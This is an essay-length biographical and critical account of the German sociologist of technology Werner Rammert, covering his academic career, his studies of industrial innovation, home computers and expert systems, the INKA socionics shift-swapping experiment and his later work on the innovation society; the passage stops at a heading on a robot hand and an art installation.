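# Werner Rammert: the career and work of a German sociologist of technology

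## Education, academic posts and retirement

Werner Rammert, born in 1949 in the Westphalian town of Oelde, is a German sociologist of technology. The field studies how societies produce, shape and use technology, and how technology shapes social life. He worked as a researcher in Göttingen and Bielefeld, became a professor at the Freie Universität Berlin (FU), and moved in 1999 to the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin), where he headed the sociology of technology unit until he retired. He wrote about technologies including the telephone, the personal computer, artificial intelligence, robots and video surveillance.

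Most of what is publicly known about Rammert's career comes from two short documents. One is *Prof. Dr. Werner Rammert*, an English profile on the website of Freie Universität Berlin (FU). It is undated but mentions a project that began in 2001, so it was written or updated after he had left for TU Berlin. The other is *Rammert, Werner 1949-*, an IxTheo authority record, which is an entry that libraries use to tell one author from another. IxTheo is a theological bibliography, but its entries on people draw on data that German libraries share. The two documents give the same account of his later career but different dates for the start of his FU professorship. Both leave large gaps in the years before it.

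### The field when Rammert entered it

When Rammert began, West German sociologists who studied technology mostly did so as industrial sociologists, researching work in factories and offices. They asked how new machines affected jobs, skills and management's control over workers. They spent much less time on where the machines came from, or why engineers and firms had built them the way they did. The sociology of technology was a small, related specialism. Rodrigo Jokisch published an early German overview of it in 1982, and Peter Weingart published another in 1989.

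The two fields were still close in the mid-1980s, as the table of contents of a large collection on technology and social change shows. Lutz (1986), in *Technik und sozialer Wandel*, gathered papers on contradictions in the rationalisation of production, new principles of rationalisation in the firm, and work and communication in computerised manufacturing. Martin Baethge wrote about whether society can master technical development, in what he called an afterword to a discussion that ought to have taken place. A separate part dealt with everyday life, including the mechanisation of private households and the history of washday. German sociologists tended to treat technology as a topic within the study of work or of the household, and few of them thought it needed a theory of its own.

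Rammert complained for decades that general social theory neglected technology. In a preface dated November 2006 and reprinted in *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* (Rammert 2016), he observed that no social theory can do without a concept of action, and that knowledge has both a theoretical tradition and its own specialist field, whereas technology had only a specialist field. He called that field a *Bindestrichsoziologie*, or "hyphenated sociology", one of the many specialist sociologies that general theorists feel free to ignore. He partly blamed a "reified" picture of technology as visible apparatus, which he traced in part to scholars' concentration on production technologies, the traditional subject of industrial sociology. He was introducing a book meant to close the gap, so he had a reason to exaggerate it. But other German writers on technology made the same complaint, and if the description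 still fitted in 2006, it must have fitted better in the 1970s.

### Studies, first posts and degrees

According to Freie Universität Berlin, Rammert studied sociology, social sciences and business administration at the universities of Bochum and Bielefeld and at Northwestern University in the United States. The profile doesn't include dates, but someone born in 1949 would normally have started in the late 1960s, when both German universities were new. Bochum began teaching in 1965, and Bielefeld in 1969 with a separate faculty of sociology. The business administration studies are relevant to Rammert's later work, which included years of research on how companies decide which technologies to develop.

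His first known post was as a research assistant at the Soziologisches Forschungsinstitut (SOFI) in Göttingen, an institute known for its studies of industrial work. He also worked in a research unit for organisational and personnel management at Bielefeld's Faculty of Sociology, either after his time at SOFI or perhaps at the same time, since the profile lists the two posts side by side. These posts are also undated, but his publications suggest that he probably spent much of the 1980s in Bielefeld. He published books on industrial innovation in 1983 and 1988, and IxTheo lists among his works a volume from a workshop on computers and everyday life held in January 1988 at Bielefeld's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research. Catalogue subject headings for his books also suggest a background in the sociology of work, as they include division of labour, works organisation, labour market research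 and occupational socialisation as well as technology assessment.

Rammert holds the degree of Dr. rer. soc. (*doctor rerum socialium*), a doctorate in the social sciences. IxTheo lists the title without a year, university or thesis, and the FU profile gives only "Dr." before his name. He most likely earned it at Bielefeld, where he studied and worked. Another sociologist completed a Dr. rer. soc. there in 1983, according to the University of Bonn's *Curriculum vitae* of him. But other universities also awarded the degree, so this is a guess.

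Rammert's first book on technology, *Soziale Dynamik der technischen Entwicklung* (1983), may have been his dissertation or a reworking of it, but the present evidence does not justify citing it as one. The date would suit a scholar in his early thirties, and the phrase "theoretical-analytical considerations" in the subtitle sounds like a thesis. However, German cataloguers usually add a note when a published book began as a dissertation, and this book's catalogue record has none. Cataloguers sometimes leave the note out, so its absence is only weak evidence that the book was not the thesis.

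The details of Rammert's habilitation are even harder to establish. The habilitation is a German qualification after the doctorate that traditionally entitled a scholar to hold a professorship. A candidate submits a second major piece of research, reviewers assess it, and the faculty then grants the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a named subject independently. For example, Rammert's former staff member Cornelius Schubert received his doctorate from TU Berlin in January 2006 and completed his habilitation there in July 2016, with the *venia legendi* for sociology. Rammert was a reviewer both times, according to TU Dortmund's *Prof. Dr. Cornelius Schubert*.

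Neither the FU profile nor the authority record mentions a habilitation for Rammert. He probably had one, because most West German sociologists who obtained a chair around 1990 did, but the law also allowed universities to accept equivalent achievements. *Das Innovationsdilemma* (Rammert, 1988), his second book on innovation, was published at about the right time to have been a habilitation thesis. The publisher's record does not confirm this, though such records seldom would.

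### The Freie Universität and its two dates

The FU's website lists Rammert as professor of "Sociology and Applied Social Science in the field of labor ..." from 1990 to 1999, but IxTheo dates his call to the FU as professor of sociology to 1993. A call (*Ruf*) is the formal offer of a professorship and comes before the appointment, so if he held only one post there, one of the two dates must be wrong.

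Rammert may have held two posts at the FU. German academics often change rank or chair within a university, and many first fill a vacant chair as a temporary deputy. He could have taught at the FU from 1990 in a temporary or lower post and received the call to a permanent or higher one in 1993. The only support for this is the difference in job titles, since the profile gives a long, specialised one and the library record gives only "sociology".

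The university profile seems more trustworthy than the library record, because universities generally get such profiles from the professors themselves and this one was written when the events were at most about a decade old. The library record is compiled from other sources. It cites the *Index Professorum*, the FU's register of its professors, and the German Wikipedia article as it stood on 11 October 2017, without stating which of them supplied the year 1993. The one note in the record that reads like a register entry gives his faculty, his subject and his move to TU Berlin in 1999, but no starting year, so the 1993 date may well come from Wikipedia. Freie Universität Berlin's *Ehemalige Hochschullehrer/innen*, the FU sociologists' own list of former colleagues, does not include Rammert.

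On balance, 1990 is the better date for when he began work as a professor at the FU, and 1993 may mark a second step. This judgement is tentative and could be wrong if the register entry differs.

According to IxTheo, Rammert became dean of the faculty of philosophy and social sciences and managing director of its Institute of Sociology in 1996. It lists no end date for either post. He may not have been dean for long, since he recalled in 2006 that the FU had given him a research semester free of teaching nine years earlier, in about 1997, and deans do not often take a semester's leave. He spent the semester reading the American pragmatists, philosophers such as John Dewey who explained action and knowledge through practice and experiment, with advice from the sociologist Hans Joas. This reading later shaped the direction of his theory of technology.

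### TU Berlin from 1999

Rammert then moved to TU Berlin, where he worked from 1999. The FU profile, the library record, Rammert's own preface and *Masterstudiengang »Soziologie technikwissenschaftlicher Richtung« an der Technischen Universität Berlin*, by his TU colleagues Knoblauch and Schubert (2010), all give this date. The library record lists his chair as sociology and technology studies (*Soziologie und Technikforschung*).

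Rammert joined an institute that had spent part of the 1990s fighting for survival in a budget crisis. Its traditional partners at the university were the architects and urban planners. According to Knoblauch and Schubert, the sociology of technology was new there, and Rammert's appointment gave the field a broad base and made the institute a firm part of the technical university's profile. They were writing to attract students to their own degree programme, so a friendly tone is to be expected, but their claim about the institute's position is plausible, because a chair in the study of technology helps sociologists justify their presence to the engineers at a technical university.

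Rammert became managing director of the sociology department in 2000. Freie Universität Berlin also lists him as spokesman of the board of his university's Center of Technology and Society, an interdisciplinary research centre. He took part in a doctoral programme on comparing societies. From 2001 the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of academic research, funded his project work in socionics, a field that combines sociology and computer science. He later helped found a degree programme and a DFG research training group at the university.

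The same profile lists him as "Managing Director" of the *Zeitschrift für Soziologie*, a leading German sociology journal. This is almost certainly a literal translation of *geschäftsführender Herausgeber*, managing editor, since journals do not normally have managing directors. He held the post at some point around or after 2001, but the profile gives no dates.

In 2006 the DFG paid for a stand-in to take over Rammert's teaching and administration for a year so that he could work on a new book. Its subject was distributed action in "hybrid constellations", by which he meant lasting arrangements of people, organisations, devices and programs that act together. He described the volume he published in the meantime as merely a preliminary sifting of material for the new book.

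### Retirement, "i.R." and "emeritus"

Rammert has retired, but neither of the two main documents gives the date. IxTheo lists him as "Prof. i.R." (*Professor im Ruhestand*, "retired professor") without a year.

Rammert probably retired in 2014 or 2015. TU Dortmund's *Englische Übersetzung erschienen*, a notice about a volume by scholars from his circle, includes the publisher's description of "a good fifteen years of research" at the unit he headed. Counted from 1999, those years end in 2014 or a little later. In 2014 Rammert also turned 65, then the ordinary pension age for Berlin civil servants, including most professors, though professors can apply to stay on. He reviewed a habilitation in July 2016, but retired professors may still act as examiners.

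The abbreviation "i.R." (*im Ruhestand*, "retired") marks a legal distinction in German that its English translation doesn't convey. Under the older law, the state released full professors from their duties (*Emeritierung*) instead of retiring them in the ordinary sense, and they kept their academic rights and a salary in place of a pension. Reforms of university law in the late 1970s closed this status to new appointees but left it to professors who already held the right. Later appointees retire with a pension like other civil servants. Rammert's first professorship dates from either 1990 or 1993, and both dates are too late for the old arrangement, so "i.R." is the formally correct style for him. Many German universities call any retired professor "emeritus" as a courtesy, and English has no common alternative, but the term would be wrong as a legal description of Rammert.

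Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, whom Rammert had thanked in 2006 as a member of his staff, is now responsible for the field at TU Berlin. The Berlin research group Science of Intelligence lists him on its page *Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer* as its representative for the sociology of technology and innovation. Rammert continued to publish. He brought out the second edition of *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* in 2016, wrote chapters on the construction industry and the history of computing that appeared in 2021, and at about 75 contributed a chapter to a Viennese handbook on cities and social change. In that chapter, *Innovation*, Rammert (2024) argued that economic success and technical novelty are too narrow a test of what counts as an innovation.

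## Studies of industrial innovation, home computers and expert systems

Between 1983 and 1998 Rammert published five books, some with colleagues, on how technologies are created and how people then use them. The first two deal with industrial companies, and the last deals with artificial intelligence programs for users such as an insurer and a heart clinic. All five are about who shapes a technology, and at what stage.

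### Innovation in industry

Rammert's *Soziale Dynamik der technischen Entwicklung* ("social dynamics of technical development", 1983) takes its example from "science-based industry", meaning branches such as chemicals and electrical engineering that grew out of laboratory research. Judging by its subtitle, the book is a theoretical argument built around this example rather than a field study. Its main claim, as the title indicates, is that technical development has a social dynamic. The example suits this claim because companies in these branches plan new technology, pay for it and employ its inventors, so it is hard to treat technical progress as something that reaches society from outside.

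*Das Innovationsdilemma* (1988) draws on empirical studies to examine technology development within companies. In its opening chapter, *Technikentwicklung und ihre betriebliche Organisation als Thema*, Rammert (1988) partly blamed the standard concepts for the neglect of where technologies come from. Economists described technical change as a shift in the production function, the relation between a firm's inputs and outputs. Sociologists graded workplaces by how far they were mechanised or automated. Both descriptions start once the machine exists, so they leave out the work of developing it. Rammert treated that work as something a company has to decide on and organise, as reflected in the title of the closing chapter, *Technikentwicklung im Unternehmen als strategische Entscheidung und organisatorisches Problem*.

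The dilemma is that a company needs innovation but also has to protect itself from it. New products open markets and new processes cut costs, but they also devalue what the company already has, including machines that run well, effective production methods and a skilled workforce. In *Ritardando and accelerando in reflexive innovation*, Rammert (2000) called this the "paradox of innovation" and credited the idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter and his phrase "creative destruction". That English paper appeared twelve years after the book, so it may not match the original wording. In 1988 Rammert also described the problem as a conflict between flexibility and calculability, which is much the same idea.

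According to the 2000 paper, mass producers coped by separating development from routine production and tying new technology to planned product changes, on a cycle of three to six years. They set up their own research departments to influence the direction of innovation, and slowed it when necessary by buying patents or making secret marketing agreements. In normal times they put radical innovations aside and preferred "defensive" ones. Outside inventors got a chance only when markets began to stagnate.

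This solution created a new difficulty. Once scientists, developers and producers each work at their own speed, the handovers between them slow the whole process down, even though each part has become faster. Rammert thought that by 2000 the old arrangement was breaking down. The German mechanical engineering industry, for example, had benefited from trust between producers and users, but these relations now made it harder for firms to adapt to different customers. He recommended networks of companies, researchers and public bodies. The paper is a broad historical sketch that relies largely on other scholars' work and gives no data to support its figures for product cycles. It is therefore better evidence of what Rammert meant by the dilemma than of how common it was.

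Eighteen years after *Das Innovationsdilemma* came out, Heidenreich (2006) wrote a two-page entry on it, *Rammert, Werner, Das Innovationsdilemma*, for a compendium of innovation research.

### Technology genesis

Around 1990, the study of where technology comes from became known in German as *Technikgenese*, or "technology genesis". Researchers in this field ask how a technology comes about and which social forces shape it. Rammert was one of its leading advocates, as was Meinolf Dierkes of the Wissenschaftszentrum Berlin, a social science research institute. In *Technikgenese in organisatorischen Kontexten*, Dierkes complained, much as Rammert did, that researchers concentrated on the consequences of technology.

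The genesis researchers were somewhat unfair to their opponents. Schlese (1995), in *Technikgeneseforschung als Technikfolgenabschätzung*, pointed out that they had portrayed them as people who took each technology as given and believed it followed its own logic. He thought the researchers' real target was technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own laws and society has to adapt. Determinism had shaped German social theory for a time, partly through a narrow reading of Marx.

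In *Wer oder was steuert den technischen Fortschritt?* ("Who or what steers technical progress?"), Rammert (1992) gave his own answer to the determinists and rejected two kinds of explanation. Some theorists explain technical change by a single overriding logic. Their theories exclude one another, since at most one logic can determine everything, and they leave people no role except to carry out technical progress or suffer it. Other theorists start from the decisions of particular actors. Rammert found that they often overrate one powerful organisation, such as a corporation or the military, and underrate the structures that determine which projects survive.

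Rammert's alternative is a "social evolutionary" model with two linked processes. The first is local variation, in which people in many separate places define what a technical project is for and at some point treat the design as settled. The second is global selection between the resulting paths of development. No actor controls both processes, so none controls the outcome, but actors still matter because they produce the variants. These variants need not be machines. Rammert, who had also studied the telephone, later gave the telephone directory and equipment leasing as examples of innovations as relevant as the technical ones.

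Rammert still gave some actors more weight than others. He argued that if a type of technology gets its "characteristic genetic make-up" in the early phases, then the cultural ideas of scientists and engineers, and the way research is embedded in society, influence its course more than other social forces do. A reader who thinks that later users can thoroughly change a technology has no reason to accept this conclusion, and some of Rammert's own case studies support that view.

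Rammert kept to the general model for decades. In his 2024 chapter on innovation, he described how pioneers in science and technology set the first direction of digital change, while most of their projects fail at the "selective filters" of organised interests because they lack venture capital, political influence or media attention, or don't fit the state's funding rules. He added that failed projects still leave behind ideas and experience that affect the long-term direction. This makes the model harder to test, since failed and successful projects alike count as having shaped the result.

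In 1993 Rammert collected his work on the field in *Technik aus soziologischer Perspektive*, a survey of the state of research, theories and case studies. It includes a plea for research on technology genesis and an essay on what such research had achieved so far. Rader (1993), who worked on systems analysis at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, reviewed the book for a journal of technology assessment, a field that tries to estimate the consequences of new technologies to inform policymakers. Quaißer (1994) also reviewed it, and both reviews were headed *Werner Rammert*. Schlese considered the book important for how technology genesis researchers in Germany presented their field, and based his own account of that field on Rammert's work.

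Schlese also raised the most serious objection to it. Sociologists of technology say that the development of a technology is open, because what counts as a working technology depends on what people come to accept as working. But they also want to predict technology and help shape it. The more open the process is, the less anyone can do either. Schlese went through the ways in which sociologists had tried to escape this contradiction and found all of them unsatisfactory so far:

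- Some described channels or paths along which technology develops, but these depend on too many social factors to explain any particular case.
- Dierkes and his colleagues looked to the *Leitbild*, a vision that guides designers. But it works only through what the designers believe, and outsiders can't control that.
- Others wanted to bring the affected groups together to negotiate the design, and ran into the ordinary limits of communication.

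Schlese had worked on Rammert's project on expert systems, so he was not a hostile outsider. He also conceded that the field had few empirical results and no agreed framework for comparing its case studies. I think his objection is right about prediction, because a model of variation and selection explains afterwards why one path won but gives little help in picking the winner in advance. The objection is weaker against the more modest aim of Rammert's computer studies, which was to find out who has influence at which point.

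### Home computers

In the 1980s Rammert led a study of how people used computers at home, as part of a research programme on socially acceptable technology design. He published it in 1991 with Böhm, Olscha and Wehner as *Vom Umgang mit Computern im Alltag* ("Dealing with computers in everyday life"), and later summarised it in a lecture to computer scientists, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation (2019). At the time of the study it was not yet clear, even to manufacturers, what a home computer was good for.

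At the time, most researchers studied young male users. Rammert's team chose a contrasting sample of younger and older men and women to find as many kinds of use as possible. Such a sample can show that a type of user exists but not how common it is. The team also looked beyond individuals and distinguished three levels at which people influenced what the computer became.

At the level of society, organisations argued in three arenas. In the market, they negotiated what a computer should cost and what it was worth to its buyers. In cultural debate, some people proposed new uses while others criticised the "computer myth". In politics and law, they debated questions such as whether hacking was a crime and which practices endangered democracy. Rammert linked each arena to a kind of power: market power, power over public debate and the power to mobilise people politically.

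The middle level consisted of groups and movements, and its results surprised the team most. A pigeon-racing club used a computer to measure flight times and improve its birds' performance. The members of a band used one to coordinate their instruments, so that they could practise separately and combine the parts afterwards. A self-help initiative organised itself by computer, and a feminist group critical of the medical profession used one to build a movement. Manufacturers had not foreseen these uses. Rammert says they later adopted such ideas from users, though in his lecture he doesn't trace how any particular idea reached a company.

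At the third level, that of the individual user, many people used the computer as an archive, for recipes or stamp collections. The team found several types of user, not only the pale young "nerd" that others had seen. "Glass bead players", named after the intellectual game in Hermann Hesse's novel, enjoyed the mental challenge. "Lifestylists" bought well-designed equipment. Tinkerers kept fitting new parts and tuning the computer's performance, and ambitious users taught themselves skills that they hoped to use at work.

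Rammert concluded that users always help shape a technology and have the most influence while it is new. Later, habits and fixed technical formats leave them less room, and those who want changes have to turn to movements, politics or alternative products. He contrasted this with the findings of the British sociologist Steve Woolgar, who had observed how a computer manufacturer "configured" its users by building limits on their behaviour into the machine. The two findings are compatible, since Woolgar studied a company and Rammert's team studied people at home. But Rammert's examples are weaker evidence of users' influence over mature products, since they come from an unusually open period and he chose them in 2019 partly for their resemblance to later practices such as self-tracking and techno music.

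### Expert systems

Rammert's next large project was on expert systems, an older kind of AI program that stores specialists' knowledge as explicit rules and draws conclusions from them. It ran from January 1990 to December 1992 at the Freie Universität Berlin and at Bielefeld's faculty of linguistics and literary studies. Rammert led it with Rüdiger Weingarten, and Schlese and Josef Wehner did much of the research. The four published the results in 1998 as *Wissensmaschinen* ("Knowledge machines").

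The organisations that commissioned expert systems hoped to make their experts' knowledge visible and keep it permanently. Rammert thought they also wanted to weaken the experts' bargaining position and eventually replace them. Critics of AI doubted that this could work. Some cited the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that people know more than they can say, and argued that experienced practitioners don't follow rules a programmer could write down. In *Nicht-explizites Wissen in Soziologie und Sozionik*, Rammert (2000) asked instead under what conditions such systems work, given that nobody can make all of an expert's knowledge explicit.

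The team followed four systems from the initial idea to their use in an organisation. The sociologists took part in the development while observing it, and analysed records of the sessions in which developers questioned the experts. They wanted to know whether the scientific ideals of AI determined what the developers built, as many people then assumed. They found that developers cited these ideals to justify their methods, but that the finished systems reflected little of them. This finding is in some tension with the 1992 article, in which Rammert gave the ideas of scientists and engineers much weight in the early phases.

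#### The heart-transplant scheduler

One system, the "OP-Manager", was for a clinic that specialised in heart transplants. Its developers wanted an objective basis for deciding the order of operations. They asked leading surgeons which medical signs made a transplant urgent, which suggested that the patient's immune system would tolerate the organ, and which personal circumstances made success more likely. They then turned the answers into rules and programmed them.

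The surgeons often gave ambiguous answers because experience had taught them that the weight of a factor depends on the case. But this kind of program can use only definite rules, so the developers kept pressing until the surgeons committed to one version, even where this went against their judgement. Rammert called this an "asymmetric translation", in which the surgeons knew more about transplants but the developers decided what form that knowledge had to take. Developers across the four projects also redefined some of the experts' rules and added their own, so the result was a new model of the work rather than a copy.

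The clinic dropped the system because it could not state its priorities as clearly as the system required. It would have had to specify how much weight to give each medical indicator, a patient's age and healthy or unhealthy behaviour, and whether competition from neighbouring clinics should count. It would also have had to say whether members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, could go ahead of other patients. Before the computer, the staff had kept the waiting list in a card index and moved a patient up by moving the card. Patients couldn't see how this worked, but Rammert says the doctors followed unspoken rules of fairness, which they negotiated from case to case. A written rule that moved members of parliament up five places would have been unacceptable to everyone.

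Rammert concluded that formal systems cannot weigh such criteria properly and that the people involved have to negotiate compromises. The case supports a narrower conclusion. Rammert himself mentions that staff intuitively moved the cards of prominent patients forward, so the clinic's difficulty was at least partly that explicit rules would have exposed favours the card index concealed. Doctors therefore had a reason to prefer the card index, but patients further down the list might well have preferred the program. Formal criteria for allocating organs were also possible in principle. Germany's Transplantation Act of 1997 required rules that reflect medical knowledge, especially about urgency and the prospect of success.

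One surgeon, who had helped develop the system, went on using it privately. He made his own decisions and then checked them against the program for gaps or mistakes. The program's rigid rules did little harm because he could ignore its answer when a case called for it, and he didn't have to defend its ranking to patients or colleagues.

#### The other three systems

The second system helped salespeople and production planners at a large industrial company combine about 700 car parts. It failed as an adviser, and in the end the staff used it only to print the result of a consultation and the invoice.

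At an insurance group, by contrast, the expert system went into regular use to rationalise clerical work. Rammert's explanation was that management was clearly more powerful than the employees whose knowledge the system contained. The fourth system was for maintenance work at another large industrial company, where employees had strong codetermination rights, which in Germany give workers a say in company decisions. Organised opposition there was strong enough to get the system rejected.

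Rammert gave two different explanations for these results. In his lecture he stressed power within the organisation, which accounts well for the contrast between the insurer and the maintenance department. In his 2000 paper he stressed how well a system fitted existing practice. He argued that a system worked only if its explicit rules didn't contradict accepted practice, it didn't restrict the professionals' unwritten rules too much, and people had room to renegotiate and try out its use. (The printed text says "no room", but this must be a slip, because he goes on to say that no system runs without such experimentation.) The second explanation fits the heart clinic better than the insurer, where the strength of management seems to have mattered more than any room for negotiation. The study covered only four cases, which all differed in several respects, so it can't show which explanation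 explains more.

These findings concern the AI of the 1990s, when developers had to extract rules from experts and write them into the program. Experts don't have to commit themselves in the same way for systems that learn from data, so the surgeons' difficulty does not apply directly to those systems. The clinic's other problem was whether it was willing to defend an explicit order of priority in public, which did not depend on how the program had obtained its rules.

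## Building a research and teaching programme at TU Berlin

Rammert studied innovation, home computers and expert systems in separate projects. At TU Berlin he had a permanent unit, and from 1999 the same interests contributed to a new degree, a series of working papers and two large DFG programmes. He shared most of this work with colleagues, so it is often hard to tell how much was his own.

### The degree programme

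The idea of teaching sociology alongside engineering was much older than Rammert's chair. Knoblauch and Schubert trace it to an institute for the sociology of firms that Götz Briefs founded in 1928 and the Nazis closed. After the war the university set up a new chair of sociology, and in 1969 it added a separate degree.

During the budget crisis of the 1990s, the institute's members worked together to keep it open. It came out of the crisis with a new degree, which Knoblauch and Schubert call an unexpected success. The degree was a Diplom, the traditional German first degree, in *Soziologie technikwissenschaftlicher Richtung*, roughly "sociology with a technological orientation". The first 45 students started in the winter semester of 2001.

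Knoblauch and Schubert credit the whole institute and don't name a founder. Rammert arrived in 1999, after most of the struggle to save the institute but two years before the degree opened. A degree with this name also needed someone to teach the sociology of technology. It is therefore reasonable to consider him one of the degree's founders, but not its sole founder.

The institute replaced the Diplom with a bachelor's and master's programme from the winter of 2007, and the master's stage began in 2010 with about 45 places. The master's students concentrated on innovation in technology, organisations, culture or urban planning. They needed no technical training to enter, although the degree's name suggested otherwise. They could work in the institute's new research laboratories, including one for technography, a method Rammert's unit had developed for observing technology at close range.

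### The working papers

The unit published its drafts as Technical University Technology Studies (TUTS) Working Papers. The series was running by 2000 and probably began no earlier than 1999, since Rammert published it as head of the unit.

Many of the papers were stages in longer projects. The first number for 2000 was a research proposal to the DFG. Meister et al. (2002) based their paper on a talk at a project meeting in the Bavarian village of Seeon. *Agents enacting social roles* (Meister et al. 2003) became a book chapter two years later. Authors also used the series to collect criticism. In one paper, Rammert thanked six colleagues and the audience of a Munich conference. In a 2015 paper he thanked another colleague, and he and his co-author then revised that paper slightly for a book. Anyone who quotes these texts should check which version they have.

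Rammert set out the method of technography in one of these papers, *Technografie trifft Theorie* (Rammert 2007). Sociologists studying how machines affected jobs had usually used questionnaires and a rough scale from hand tools to automatic plants, which was too coarse to show how people and machines share a task. In technography, researchers watch people and machines at work in laboratories, operating theatres, cockpits and call centres, and describe in detail what each contributes. They deliberately include breakdowns, because these reveal things that nobody notices when all goes well.

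Rammert counted his own company studies of 1988 among the forerunners of technography. In them he followed the development of a maintenance-free ball bearing, an ironing machine, an electronically controlled sorting system and a cancer drug. Cornelius Schubert, a member of his staff, used technography in hospitals. According to TU Dortmund, Schubert wrote his doctoral thesis on technology in the operating theatre, and he and Rammert edited a volume on technography in 2006.

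Rammert hoped that such close studies would also identify arrangements of people and machines that would be central to future society. This seems too ambitious for the method. By studying a breakdown in one operating theatre, researchers can learn how a team and its equipment depend on each other, but they need other evidence to judge whether the same holds elsewhere, especially if they picked the case because it was unusual.

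### Socionics and the hospital experiment

The unit's first large project was in socionics. Malsch, Florian and colleagues (1996), in *Sozionik*, introduced the field by asking how technology can learn from society. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (2007), in *Socionics*, compared it to bionics, in which engineers borrow from nature, for example by modelling the hook-and-loop fastener on burrs. Socionics researchers would borrow from sociology to design systems of many software agents, programs that act independently on someone's behalf.

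Computer scientists had reason to want this help because independent programs can compete for the same resource, undo each other's work or spread misleading information. Strict rules limit the disorder, but if they leave participants no freedom, a system such as an electronic marketplace is useless. Sociologists had long studied the same problem, which they called social order, in human societies. They would benefit too, because they would have to state their theories precisely enough for a programmer to use.

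The DFG opened a socionics programme in 1998 and funded it for six years. Sociologists and computer scientists had to apply jointly, and the DFG chose six of the more than twenty pairs that applied. Rammert's partner was Hans-Dieter Burkhard, a specialist in artificial intelligence at Berlin's Humboldt-Universität. They called their project INKA, from the German for "integration of cooperative agents in complex organisations". The DFG's project record, *Integration kooperationsfähiger Agenten in komplexen Organisationen*, lists the project as running from 1999 to 2005. The FU profile dates Rammert's socionics funding from 2001, but Schubert was already working on INKA in May 2000, so the earlier date is right.

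Burkhard and Rammert (2000), in *Integration kooperationsfähiger Agenten in komplexen Organisationen*, started from a problem similar to the one at the heart clinic. Organisations pursue conflicting goals, and their staff cope through informal deals. A company that installs a computer system can make everyone follow one consistent set of rules, which staff will resist, or it can copy its existing structure into the software, which reproduces the contradictions without the informal channels people use to get round them. Burkhard and Rammert hoped that agents able to negotiate with each other and with people would avoid both problems. They planned to try this on treatment planning in a university hospital, first in a simulation and eventually in daily operation.

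The team ended up with a smaller task, swapping work shifts among hospital staff. Rammert and five co-authors reported the results in *Construction and Evaluation of Social Agents in Hybrid Settings* (Meister, Schröter and colleagues, 2007). They tested the system in a laboratory and didn't aim to produce a better rostering tool.

#### How the agents negotiated

From studies of real staff, the sociologists derived six "social types". The "family type", for example, preferred early and night shifts, cared about money and rarely compromised. The "team type" would take any shift and cared about reputation and good relations with colleagues. Each agent played one type and scored every shift *s* with a formula:

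*u(s) = w₁ · L(s) + w₂ · Σ cᵢ · kᵢ(s)*

Here *L(s)* is how much the agent wants that time off, and its weight *w₁* is negative, so a shift that clashes with a strong wish gets a low score. The second part adds up what the agent gains by working the shift in economic, cultural, social and symbolic capital, four kinds that come from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. The factors *cᵢ* express how much the agent's type values each kind.

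The agent then tried to exchange its worst shift for a better one. Over time it accepted less attractive swaps but also broke off talks more quickly over a bad offer. It recorded how negotiations had gone with each partner and with that partner's type. A failed deal with one "family type" therefore made it slightly less likely to approach another.

#### What the experiment found

Human volunteers played the same six roles through a screen that gave them the same information as the agents. The team slowed the agents down to human speed to keep the volunteers from finding out whether they were dealing with a person or a program. Some groups were all people, some were all agents, and some were mixed.

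The team rated each finished roster from 0 to 10. Satisfaction, the average share of leisure wishes that participants had fulfilled, made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how few negotiations had failed. The average scores were:

| Social types in the group | Agents only | Mixed | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 5.22 | 7.20 | 8.53 |
| Several types in equal groups | 6.80 | 8.02 | 8.45 |
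| Several types with an outsider | 6.87 | 8.19 | 8.29 |
| All six types | 7.54 | 8.27 | 8.20 |
| All groups | 6.59 | 7.94 | 8.37 |

The team had expected variety to help, since people who want different things have more to trade. It helped the agents and the mixed groups but not the all-human groups. The team had also wrongly predicted that the pattern of types in a group would matter more than which types they were. Groups that included the team type averaged 7.94, while those with the self-confident type averaged only 7.02.

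The people-only groups did best overall. Meister and colleagues called this "irritating", because by their own theory the mixed groups should have done best. They noticed that the volunteers interpreted their roles loosely, tried out tactics such as waiting for a good offer, and learned from one round to the next. The agents could do none of this, and had lost their main advantage, speed.

I think the lead of the people-only groups is less certain than it looks. There were few such groups, and those with a limited set of types happened to include types that negotiated well. The fairest comparison is between the groups with all six types, where the mixed groups scored 8.27 and the people-only groups 8.20. That is practically a tie, given that identical set-ups gave different results from one run to the next. Some volunteers also strayed from their roles. The agents did clearly worse on their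 own, but the experiment doesn't show whether people do better with or without them.

### The innovation society

In his later programme, Rammert returned to innovation, his oldest subject, but no longer studied it only in companies. In May 2011 the DFG approved research training group 1672, "Innovation Society Today: The Reflexive Creation of Novelty", in which doctoral students would work on the subject for a fixed term. TU Berlin's announcement, *Neues DFG-Graduiertenkolleg zu „Innovationsgesellschaft heute* (2011), lists Rammert as spokesman. Seven of the 16 applicants came from the Institute of Sociology, and the partners included an arts university and the research laboratories of Deutsche Telekom. The DFG granted well over two million euros for four and a half years, and the first doctoral students were due to start in April 2012.

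*GRK 1672*, the DFG's later record, gives the term as 2012 to 2021 and lists Arnold Windeler, an organisational sociologist at the institute, as spokesman. Rammert is no longer among the participants. Two periods of four and a half years would run from April 2012 to autumn 2016 and then to spring 2021. Windeler probably took over for the second period at the latest, since Rammert had retired by then.

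#### The thesis

The group's thesis was that innovation has changed in three ways. It has become "reflexive", meaning that people pursue it deliberately and draw on a growing body of knowledge about how it works. Networks, rather than single entrepreneurs, now produce it. And people now expect it everywhere, including in politics, the arts and private life. Rammert, Windeler and colleagues (2016) added in their introduction to the group's main book, *Innovationsgesellschaft heute*, that the stages of innovation increasingly overlap. For instance, researchers think about patents while still doing basic research, and companies test products on the public during development.

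Passoth and Rammert (2015), in *Fragmentale Differenzierung und die Praxis der Innovation*, set two conditions for an innovation, because the thesis would be trivial if anything new counted as one. An innovation must combine objects, practices and ideas in a new way, and people must come to recognise and adopt it by some standard of value, which need not be profit. Trousers for women were an innovation because the practice lasted, spread beyond fashion and drew on the idea of equal rights, whereas changing hemlines are just fashion.

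Passoth and Rammert also thought that these standards were mixing. Sociologists often divide modern society into areas with their own goals, such as profit in the economy, knowledge in science and power in politics. Electric cars don't fit this scheme well because they involve battery research, business models, energy policy and ecology all at once. Passoth and Rammert called the resulting order "fragmental differentiation" and suspected that it was becoming more important than the older division.

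#### A robot hand and an art installation

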